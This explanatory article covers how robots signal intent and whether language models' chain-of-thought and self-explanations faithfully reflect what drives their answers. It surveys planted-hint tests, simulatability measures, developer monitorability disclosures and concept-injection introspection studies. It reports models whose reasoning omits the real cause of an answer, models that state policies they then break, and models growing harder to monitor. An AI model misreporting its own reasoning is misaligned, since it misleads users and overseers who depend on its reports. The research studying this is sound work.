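# How AI systems convey their internal state to people through text, speech, images and actions

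## What it means for a machine to convey its internal state

An AI system conveys its internal state when its words, sounds, images or movements let a person work out what is going on inside it, such as what it is about to do, how certain it is, or whether a part has failed. Roboticists study this because people who share a pavement or a factory floor with a machine have to plan around its next move. Researchers who work on language models, the systems behind chatbots, study it because they want to oversee these models partly by reading what the models write about their own reasoning, which works only if the writing is accurate.

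When a delivery robot on a pavement is about to turn left across a pedestrian's path, it can show the words "turning left" on a screen, play them through a loudspeaker, project an arrow onto the ground where it will go, or lean left and slow down. Engineers have tried all of these methods. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) filmed a four-legged robot that announced its turns by text, synthetic voice, lights or a lean of the body. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, a review of 77 papers by Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023), describes a robotic forklift that projected its coming path into the space around it.

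Some of the four versions are easier to use than others. An arrow on the ground marks the spot itself. The word "left" takes an extra mental step, as Pascher and colleagues point out for all information that has no fixed place in the surroundings. Someone walking towards the robot has to remember that its left is her right. Traffic noise drowns out speech, text is useless to a person who cannot read the language, and a lean is visible from most sides but could mean several things.

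### States, signals and cues

A machine's internal state is whatever inside it drives its behaviour, such as its goal, plan, confidence or detection of a fault. The term does not imply feeling. Intent is a narrower term for the outcome a system is set to bring about and the next steps it has selected to do so. The delivery robot's intent is to bring a parcel to a certain door and, for now, to turn left at this corner. Some roboticists use "intent" more loosely. Of the 172 "intents" that Pascher and colleagues counted, only 54% concerned coming movements; the others drew a person's attention, reported a state or gave an instruction. The channel, which many papers call the modality, is the form the message takes: text, speech, image or action.

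An explicit signal, such as a sentence or an indicator light, is produced to inform people. An implicit cue, such as the path of a moving arm, serves another purpose, but people also learn from it. Writers define the distinction differently, and Campos and Adorno (2024) compare several definitions in *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*. Under some, a message is explicit if the sender conveys it deliberately; others also require that it be unambiguous. Campos and Adorno instead call a message explicit if the receiver can interpret it directly and implicit if she has to infer something. They move away from deliberateness because people adjust their facial expressions when they know someone is watching, so the same smile could count as either explicit or implicit.

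The robot's lean raises the same difficulty. If the robot has to slow down to take the corner safely, the slowing is an implicit cue by any definition. But if a designer adds a lean that the turn does not need, its only purpose is to inform. Judged by purpose, the lean is an explicit signal, yet the pedestrian still has to infer what it means. Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Communicative Robot Signals*, ask separately whether anyone intended the signal and whether the receiver has to interpret it. That seems the clearer way to handle borderline cases.

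In a robot of this kind, the plan can be stored in the software as a path that an engineer can look up. A language model has no such obvious place to look. It is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Between input and output, the network computes layers of numbers called activations. Any goal, plan or degree of confidence the model has while it writes must be somewhere in these activations. No programmer puts it there by hand; training shapes the network that computes them. When a user asks the model why it gave an answer, it generates the explanation through the same fragment-by-fragment process, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes the activations behind the answer.

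### From state to belief

Several steps connect a machine's internal state to what a person ends up believing. For example, a delivery robot's planner holds a path that bends left at the corner, which is the state. Software turns the path into a message by a rule, such as showing a certain phrase on a screen whenever the heading is due to change by more than thirty degrees. This conversion is the encoding, and the lit letters on the screen are the signal. A pedestrian notices the letters and interprets them, which is the reading. She comes to believe that the robot will cut across her path, so she stops and waits.

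The scheme adds detail to an older, simpler one that Holthaus and colleagues set out, in which a sender transmits a message to a receiver through a channel and noise interferes on the way. They also borrow from research on animal behaviour the idea that a signal's message is the function it has in the receiver's mental model. The sender's and receiver's models never match exactly when the two are different species, and Holthaus and colleagues think the same is true of robots and people. An implicit cue needs no designer for the encoding step, because the motor commands that carry out the turn also produce the movement that the pedestrian sees.

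Conveying an internal state can fail at the first step, because the system has no accurate access to the state it reports on. The closest example is in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 a dilemma where going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model went straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures, since the numbers were equal. When the genders were swapped, it swerved. It chose to kill the men both times, so the principle it cited can hardly have determined its choice. An outside observer cannot tell whether the model lacked access to what drove its choice or had access and reported it badly. The case is not typical, since only 5 to 15% of explanations across the models tested were so misleading that every predictor who relied on them went wrong.

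A correct report can also be lost or distorted before it reaches a person. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) showed the same set of robot messages to 97 people in online videos and to 139 visitors at a science museum in Munich. The share of correct readings was 0.65 online and 0.35 in the museum. They suspect that ambient noise, awkward viewing angles and visual distraction lowered the museum score, but the experiment does not separate these causes. Distraction is arguably a problem with the reader more than the signal, but when people see a light from the wrong side, the signal itself is clearly degraded.

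Finally, a person may misread a signal that arrives intact. The same robot signalled a left turn by running a yellow light along its LED strip, like a car's indicator, but only 33% of responses identified a turn. When a small humanoid robot mounted on top turned its head, pointed and said "Turning left", 77% did. Schreiter and colleagues think the indicator convention is less clear away from road traffic. The fix depends on which step failed, since a brighter light would not correct a report that was already wrong when the machine sent it.

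### Telling someone and letting them see

The pedestrian can learn about the turn from the screen or from the slowing wheels, but in different ways. The philosopher H. P. Grice explained this difference for people in *Meaning* (1957). He imagines making Mr X believe that his wife is too familiar with Mr Y, either by showing him a photograph of the two together or by drawing the scene for him. The photograph would convince Mr X even if someone had left it in the room by accident. The drawing would convince him only if he took it as an attempt to inform him rather than a doodle. Grice counts only the drawing as meaning something in the full sense. He draws the same contrast between a policeman who stops a car by standing in its way and one who stops it by waving.

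*Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy* (Csibra, 2010) summarises an analysis in which a communicator intends to produce a response in an audience, intends the audience to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to help bring about the response. Csibra adopts Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's terms, calling the first an informative intention and the second a communicative intention. A person can have an informative intention without a communicative one, as when she plants a hint and hopes nobody will trace it to her, but a communicative intention needs an informative one to refer to. An audience, however, can recognise that someone is trying to communicate before it knows what they mean. Csibra's example is hearing someone speak a foreign language, and a passer-by is in much the same position when a robot beeps insistently at her.

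The words on the delivery robot's screen work like the drawing. A pedestrian who took them for an advertisement would learn nothing about the turn. The intention recognised by a pedestrian who understands them is most naturally the designers'. Grice made a similar point about traffic lights. It would be odd to say that somebody means "stop" each time the light turns red, yet the meaning still refers in some way to somebody's intentions. A language model's sentences fit this account less neatly because no engineer chose them. It is an open question whether the model has anything that deserves to be called a communicative intention, but we can test whether its sentences are accurate without answering it.

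The slowing wheels work like the photograph. They are evidence of the turn because they are part of it, and they would be even if the street were empty and nobody had thought about pedestrians. What an onlooker learns from such evidence depends on what she expected. *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025) holds more generally that any deviation from a robot's expected behaviour can convey information about the task. A robot that slows at every corner, whether or not it turns, therefore reveals little by slowing.

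This kind of evidence has an advantage over telling because the onlooker does not have to trust anyone's word. The advantage shrinks when designers exaggerate movements for the onlooker's benefit, because an exaggerated lean can be false, just as a statement can. People also read meaning into movements that nobody designed to convey anything. Holthaus and colleagues mention a wheeled robot that moved to reset its navigation software, which onlookers took for confusion or extra care.

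### Predicting a machine as if it had beliefs

People who describe a robot as confused or careful are using a method that the philosopher Daniel Dennett described in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one works from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one works from the program and assumes that the machine runs as designed. Even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated to predict this way, so a human opponent did better to adopt the intentional stance, which means attributing certain information and goals to the computer, working out the most rational move, and expecting the computer to make it.

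A pedestrian can do the same with the delivery robot without knowing anything about its software. The robot has a parcel for number 14, which is round the corner to the left, so she predicts that it will turn left. A simpler method, the teleological stance, explains an action by its end state and the physical constraints, without referring to beliefs or desires.

Predicting a robot's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it does not show what the robot is like inside. Dennett says explicitly that his definition does not imply that such systems really have beliefs and desires, only that ascribing them lets one explain and predict behaviour. He adds that the predictions are the same if one speaks of an information store and goal specifications instead. Ten years later, *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) makes a stronger claim, arguing that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts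 reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. One can use the strategy without accepting that claim. Dennett's own examples show that the strategy requires little of the mechanism. They include a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough, and an electrician who planned the protection of a water pump by supposing that lightning always wants the best way to ground.

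A known weakness of the stance is that it assumes the system is well designed and working properly. If the delivery robot's left wheel jams, the robot will veer left, and a pedestrian who reasons from goals will conclude that it has an errand on that side of the street. Dennett notes that breakdowns are predictable only from the physical stance.

### Accuracy, prediction and trust

Researchers judge signals by several measures, and a signal can score well on one and badly on another. An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the behaviour, rather than merely sounding right. Faithfulness is hard to check because the checker needs independent knowledge of the cause. Simulatability is easier to check, and measures how well an observer who has the explanation can predict what the system will do on other inputs. Mayne and colleagues use simulatability to test faithfulness, on the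 principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict behaviour in related cases. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, are more cautious and note that an explanation can improve prediction even if it was made up after the fact. For example, a model might reject loan applications by postcode but cite income in its explanations. Since income and postcode are correlated, a reader who believes the explanation will predict most decisions correctly, but will probably be wrong about a rich applicant from a poor district.

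For movement the corresponding measure is legibility. A movement is legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it early, an idea that roboticists have made exact enough for a machine to plan by. (Schreiter and colleagues use the word differently, for the share of people who read a message correctly.)

Confidence and trust describe the observer. Confidence is how sure she is of her own judgement, and trust is how far she is willing to rely on the machine. Studies usually measure both by asking for a rating, which can go up without her having learned anything true. She normally cannot look at the internal state, so she has to judge the signal by what she can see, such as whether it is fluent and detailed, whether it fits what she already thinks, or perhaps simply whether the machine offered a reason at all. A system can produce all of these qualities even if the explanation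 has nothing to do with its state. Her trust then depends on these qualities, while her predictions can improve only if the signal gives her new information about the state.

A model's explanation can make people more confident in predicting its answers without making their predictions much more accurate. Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict how the language model GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. Mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain too small to draw conclusions from with so few participants, and some people did worse with the explanation. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as a case in which a persuasive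 detail had no bearing on the model's next answer.

People's confidence in their own decisions can rise in the same way. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first answered a hard question alone, then saw an AI's prediction, then its explanation. The explanation raised their mean confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy beyond what the prediction alone had achieved. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more an explanation convinced people that an answer was correct, the worse they became at noticing wrong answers.

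Explanations do not always raise trust. The literature summary in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) lists studies of chatbots in which trust rose, but also studies of recommender systems and news in which it did not change. People can also predict a system better while feeling less confident. In Cohen and colleagues' videos, viewers predicted the robot's next action correctly about 44% of the time when it leaned, crouched or gestured, and 14% of the time when it gave no signal. Yet their confidence was about 4.2 out of 7 with a signal and 4.7 without one. Differences in trust between the kinds of signal were not statistically significant.

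## Written explanations and whether they help a reader predict the model

Language models explain their answers in two kinds of text. Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is the working a model writes before its answer. The model writes an after-the-fact explanation once it has answered. Hong and Roth collected both from the same models. They got reasoning text by telling the model to think step by step before answering, and explanations by asking it to justify its answer without changing it.

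Both come out of the same fragment-by-fragment process, but they stand in different places. Reasoning text becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so a model can use it as a person uses scrap paper, working out 17 × 6 on one line and picking up the 102 on the next. An explanation written afterwards cannot have affected the answer. The model composes it from the question, the answer and whatever else is in the conversation, which is mostly what an outsider would have to go on too. (Experiments on introspection ask whether it can also draw on its own activations.)

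Users often see only an edited version of the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's activations, the raw reasoning text, a processed version of that text such as a provider's summary, and the explanation in the chat window. A summary can drop the hesitations and changes of mind that would have shown a reader how sure the model was. It can also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

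### Why fluent text can miss the cause

Ordinary training does little to check a model's explanation against the behaviour it describes. Pres, Ruis and colleagues point out in *Self-CTRL* (2026) that training usually scores one response at a time, so a model can learn to describe itself plausibly in one conversation and act differently in the next. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, it said it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes. A user then asked it to argue that non-western thinkers should be ignored, and it complied.

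They also found the gap in a task that didn't involve morals or manners. They trained a model to imitate flips of named coins, each with its own hidden bias, and then asked it to state the biases. When the model had seen a coin's flips but had never been told the coin's bias, it could act on the bias but could not report it. Its stated biases for these coins did not track its own flips at all, with an R² of −0.23, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below zero is worse than always guessing the average.

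There is more reason to expect reasoning text to be accurate, since the answer may depend on it, but it can also be misleading. A model may settle on an answer early and keep writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) calls this "performative" reasoning in its survey of earlier work. Or the model may need the extra computation that writing allows, since the network runs again for each new fragment of text, while the words describe something other than that computation.

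*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a naturally occurring case. A user gave the model Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to pick two and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 attempts. The reason given in its reasoning text was that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts. The show was just as famous as before, so its position must have been the main reason for the choice, yet the reasoning text did not mention it.

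### The planted-hint test

A tester has to know what caused an answer to catch an explanation that leaves the cause out, so in 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues planted a cause themselves. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they added biasing features to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and showed that these swayed models on a set of hard reasoning tasks without appearing in the reasoning text.

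The test has since become standard, and *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version. The researchers first collect questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, then ask them again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, because the hint almost certainly caused the switch. Another language model then checks whether the reasoning text mentions the hint's influence. Open-ended questions work better here than multiple choice because a model answering them is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

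Suppose a model gets 200 questions right without hints. When given hints, it changes its answer on 50 of them, and it acknowledges the hint in its reasoning text for 20 of those 50. Its score is 20 out of 50, or 40%. The other 150 questions, on which it ignored the hint, do not affect the score.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the test with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of candour. Young then tested 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 exam questions. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training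 predicted this rate better than its size did.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also varies with the kind of hint. Across the models Young tested, hints that appealed to consistency were acknowledged 35.5% of the time, and hints that gave the user's own opinion 53.9%. A study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, which Young also cites, found that the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single percentage for a model therefore depends heavily on which hints the testers chose.

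Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. He suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. That may be right, but the gap may also arise because final answers are much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer misses most of the acknowledgements.

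A model could also earn a high score by crediting the hint every time. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues added cases in which the hint matched the answer the model would have given anyway, so crediting the hint would be a mistake. They asked two models, with reasoning text switched off, why they had given their answers. On exam questions, the large Qwen3.5-397B credited the hint in 38% of the cases where it had affected the answer and 3% of those where it had not. For the small Qwen3-8B, the figures were 9% and 1%. When the hint was a user's opinion about a moral dispute, neither model credited it more than 1% of the time.

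They then trained both models to explain themselves better. On the moral disputes, Qwen3-8B now credited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where it had mattered, which is a very good result by the usual scoring. But it also credited the opinion in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made no difference, so it had learned to mention hints without learning when they matter.

The test is also becoming harder to use. Mayne and colleagues point out that it works only if the hint fools the model, which happens less often as models improve. Karvonen and colleagues had the same problem with Qwen3.5-397B, which so rarely gave a consistently wrong answer to exam questions that they had to point hints at random options, including the correct one. For the strongest closed models, the published evidence now consists largely of the developers' own audits.

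### Predicting the model's next answer

Simulatability tests avoid the problem by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict the model, whatever the cause of its answer was. Suppose a model reads a patient's record and concludes that he has heart disease. An observer has to predict its verdict on a second patient who differs only in age. Over 100 such pairs, an observer who knows the model's first verdict but not its explanation gets 70 right. With the explanation she gets 79 right. The gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%. Had she started at 85, the same 9 points would have been 60% of what was possible. As a formula, the normalised gain is

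(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

A value of 1 means the explanation makes prediction perfect, 0 means it adds nothing, and a negative value means it misleads.

Mayne and colleagues computed this for 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas for a self-driving car. Except for the dilemmas, each pair of questions came from real records that differed in at most two features. The observers were five language models.

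Every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers. With GPT-5.2, for example, observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, about 35% of the possible gain. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger models' explanations helped more, but only up to a modest size. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining gap. For Qwen 3 32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved 78% of the possible gain, compared with 36% from the explanations.

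The results behind these averages vary widely by subject. Explanations delivered 43% of the possible gain on diabetes but only 6% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30% on the dilemmas, so observers would have predicted it better by ignoring its explanations. In a smaller trial on questions about social stereotypes, two models scored 9% and 3%. On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation was changed, but not when race or sex was changed, which is evidence against the idea that models hide their prejudices. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly have trouble putting into words how they weigh the features that matter.

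An explanation might also help only because it contains sensible remarks about the subject, such as heart disease. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasized a mix of low pay, junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed the case so that she had worked there longer and had more education, the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted the model's new answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

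Such cases were the exception. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations delivered 35.9% of the possible gain in prediction, and explanations from other models delivered 31.7%. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, and the result supports that. But explanations from other models still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

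### People and other observers

Hong and Roth's 28 participants gained only 2 percentage points from the explanations. Two language models, given the same kind of yes-or-no general knowledge questions, gained about 31 points (the weaker one) and 15 points (the stronger one). The models had to decide whether they could infer an answer at all, so some of their gain may be an artefact of explanations making them readier to guess. Still, the language model and the human participants made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Results from artificial observers are therefore weak evidence about human readers.

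Participants' written comments show when an explanation helped them predict the model's answer to a follow-up question. They did well when the explanation named a criterion that the follow-up answer also depended on. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give free school lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant inferred from it that the model would answer that few pupils are guaranteed lunch. Participants struggled when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not covered. When the follow-up was nearly the same as the original question, they had usually guessed right before reading the explanation.

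In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Reasoning text raised a language model's accuracy in predicting the next answer by 18 to 24 points, while after-the-fact explanations raised it by only 3 to 4. Quoting the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the answer, as measured by a separate method, raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When a language model reworded that evidence in more fluent prose, the gain shrank to about 2 points.

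Other studies did not find that reasoning text helps more than explanations. In Hong and Roth's first study, the two helped about equally. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped more, perhaps because the reasoning texts were five times as long, which made the useful part harder to find. The passages probably account for the difference, because reasoning text about a passage tells the observer what the passage says, which helps with the next question whichever model is answering. Llama 3's reasoning text raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama 3 by 24 points and about other models by 18, so only the remaining 6 points can reflect anything specific to Llama 3.

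### Why one study found no gain

Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations on behaviour that nobody had designed. They ran a model 30 times on each of many thousands of prompts, mostly real user conversations, and had another model flag anything unexpected. An automated investigator then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to see which edits changed the behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code. It said that a function called with 10 and 2 returned numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returned numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

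Five language models, from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, acted as observers and predicted whether the edit in each experiment would change the behaviour. They answered first from the conversation alone, then with the model's explanation of itself added. The explanations did not improve any observer's predictions for either of the models under study, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B.

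| Study | What the model was doing | Observers | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Yes-or-no verdicts on records and dilemmas | Five language models | 11 to 37% of the possible gain |
| Hong and Roth, general knowledge | Yes-or-no answers | 28 people and two language models | People 2 points, models about 15 and 31 |
| Hong and Roth, passages | Short answers from a text | One language model, with a second as a check | 3 to 4 points, or 18 to 24 for reasoning text |
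| Karvonen and colleagues | Unexpected behaviour in open conversation | Five language models | None |

The choice of model does not explain the disagreement with Mayne and colleagues, because both studies tested Qwen3-8B. In the Mayne study, its explanations delivered 29% of the possible gain. Karvonen and colleagues ran it without reasoning text, but Mayne and colleagues found that varying the amount of reasoning in two other models made little difference.

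The formula can't explain the difference either, because dividing by the possible gain makes a small improvement look larger but cannot change a result of zero. What the observer saw before getting the explanation might explain it. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, an observer without the explanation saw only the question and a verdict, whereas Karvonen and colleagues showed theirs the model's whole response, which was often long. An explanation has less to add when the observer has already read several paragraphs of the model's writing.

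The observers' ability explains some of the variation in the size of the gain. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the three weaker observers gained 11 or 12 points and the two stronger ones about 5. Part of these gains came from correcting a common error. Without an explanation, observers tended to expect the answer to change when it did not, and the weaker ones did so most. But ability cannot explain all of the variation, because even the stronger observers got about 23% of the possible gain, while the weak observers in the later study gained nothing.

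The remaining explanation is the difference in task, which Karvonen and colleagues also suspect, and I think the case for it is good. A medical record has a dozen named features, so an explanation of which ones counted will often apply directly to a second record in which one or two have changed. In an open conversation the cause can be anything, even the name of a variable, and an explanation that leaves it out doesn't help. The screening also selected unexpected behaviour, so the obvious explanation was more likely to be wrong. The weak results on moral dilemmas and stereotypes also support this explanation. The case still has a gap, because nobody has yet given the same observers both tasks.

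### Training models to explain themselves

Karvonen and colleagues trained both models on the investigator's reports, which list the causes of a behaviour and the experiments that support them. The models learned to write explanations in this style, which helped the weakest observers but made the strongest less accurate. The new explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these were often false. Strong observers deferred to them even though they could predict well from the conversation alone.

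Pres and colleagues had more success. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe how it handles a category of request, had it respond to an actual request from that category, and rewarded descriptions that matched the response. An outside model's score at predicting refusals from the descriptions rose from 36% to 92%. This method may have worked better because the reward depended on the model's own behaviour instead of on resemblance to a good report. The narrower task may also have helped, since it covered only refusing or complying instead of everything that can go wrong in a conversation.

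### Whether the tests measure faithfulness

All these tests measure faithfulness indirectly, because researchers cannot observe it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) states that no gold standard exists for the faithfulness of reasoning text. Human judgments cannot serve as one, because people cannot see inside the model and can only say whether the text seems right.

Results also depend on the test. Young used three methods to classify the same 10,276 responses. The methods differed in what counted as admitting an influence, and their acknowledgement rates were up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that stated the user's opinion, agreement between methods fell as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

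In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced another family of tests, in which they cut the reasoning text short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and checked whether the model's answer changed. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is removed, the model probably did not need that half. They found that how much the answer depended on the text varied greatly from task to task. But a model can depend on text that describes its computation badly, or write an accurate description that it did not need.

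*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) combines the two ideas in a stricter requirement. The reasoning text should be enough to determine the answer, and it should contain everything in the prompt that affected the answer. A planted hint that changes the answer but not the text violates the second condition. This definition is clearer than an acknowledgement rate and also applies when there is no hint. But even when the text meets both conditions, a human reader may not understand the words in the way the model uses them.

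It is probably best to read each result literally. An acknowledgement rate measures how often a model mentions one kind of planted influence, and a simulatability gain measures how much a particular observer improved on particular questions. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) similarly treats existing measures as proxies whose agreement needs testing, and recommends using several.

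### Text that is true and text that is enough

Li and colleagues argue that it takes separate evidence to show that an explanation matches the cause of an answer and that it helps the reader. They give one example of an explanation that only matches the cause and one of an explanation that only helps the reader.

In the first, the model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in computer code. When the researchers altered its activations along a direction associated with spotting a vulnerability, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random alterations. This is modest evidence that the written reasoning step corresponds to something that affects the answer. Three OpenAI models then graded the analyses. They matched the human grades only 42% of the time, even though they had the code, the reasoning text and the correct answer. Marking every analysis correct would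 have scored 53%. All three accepted a claim that stray null characters would overflow a block of memory, which human reviewers rejected because the functions involved all stop at the first null character.

In the second case, a monitor correctly picked out the answers that a hint from an authority had changed. But a rule that used only the final answer did just as well, and seven attempts to locate the mechanism inside the model failed. So the monitor's success is not evidence that the reasoning text was faithful.

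Written explanations can also omit what a reader needs to predict the model. Karvonen and colleagues report that when a user asked Qwen3-8B for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator, the model wrote about the peace-seeking Wilson of the history books in 29 of 30 attempts. In 27 of the 30, its reasoning text planned the geopolitics but did not mention how it would portray him. Those texts may well have been accurate as far as they went, but a reader could not have learned from them that the model was about to ignore the request, or that replacing Wilson's name with a fictional one would cut the peaceful portrayal to 3 in 30 attempts.

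### What developers disclose

In its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful. Developers now report more. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. It looked for five things: outside access to the raw reasoning text and to details of the model's design, whether the text is readable, whether it is faithful, how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses, and how much reading the text improves on monitoring the model's actions alone. Each has come from at least one developer, but no developer has provided all five.

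The published evidence on faithfulness is limited. Anthropic publishes scores from an automated audit, which show some unfaithful thinking in every model but less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text was less faithful than its predecessor's in some scenarios. Google DeepMind does not report faithfulness systematically in its safety documents, though its researchers have published on it separately. Each company uses its own tests, so the three cannot be ranked.

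The companies have been fairly open about their models becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" for GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it described the model's reasoning text as legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

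Outsiders can rarely check such statements because doing so requires the raw text. Developers have reasons to withhold it, since rivals could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore propose giving access only to vetted evaluators. Several developers set a precedent in early 2026, when they let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, read the raw reasoning of their internal models for a pilot assessment.

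## Reports of hidden states and translations of them into text

To test whether a model can report on its activations, and not just on text that an outsider can also read, researchers need a state that appears nowhere in the conversation. They create one by changing the activations directly instead of changing the prompt, as they do when they plant hints.

### Concept injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls this method concept injection. The first step is to find the pattern of activations that goes with a concept. For bread, an experimenter prompts the model with "Tell me about bread", records the activations just before its reply, and subtracts the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". Suppose one layer of the network held only three numbers (real layers hold thousands). If they are (5, 1, 2) for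 bread and average (2, 1, 3) for the other words, the pattern for bread is (3, 0, −1).

Researchers then multiply this pattern by a chosen strength and add it to the model's activations while the model works on something unrelated. At strength 2, the three numbers change by +6, 0 and −2. In symbols, the activations *h* become *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the pattern and α is the strength.

In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. The model had to say whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The text is identical with and without an injection, so a model that can tell the two apart must be using its activations. In one case, Lindsey injected a pattern taken from a prompt in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 replied at once that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought, and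 connected it with loudness or shouting.

An injected pattern also makes the model more likely to write about the concept, so the model could identify the concept from its own reply. After writing a few sentences about loaves and ovens, for example, it could work out that the concept was bread. A trial therefore counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, claimed to detect something before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

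### Four criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria, including accuracy and grounding. An accurate report describes the state truthfully. To be grounded, the description must also depend causally on the state, so that it would change if the state did. If a model says it is a transformer because it learned that sentence in training, its report is accurate but not grounded.

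The third criterion, internality, closes the loophole above by requiring that the state not influence the report through the model's own earlier output. The fourth, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register something about the state before reporting it, instead of turning the state directly into words. Suppose an injection pushes a model to say "love", and someone asks what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about" and then finish with "love" without having registered anything about the state. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model detected an injection, because a push toward saying "love" does not by itself produce a "yes".

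The experiment tests the first three criteria fairly directly. It gives only indirect evidence for the fourth, as Lindsey acknowledges, and much of the later dispute is about that criterion.

### How often models succeed

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one.

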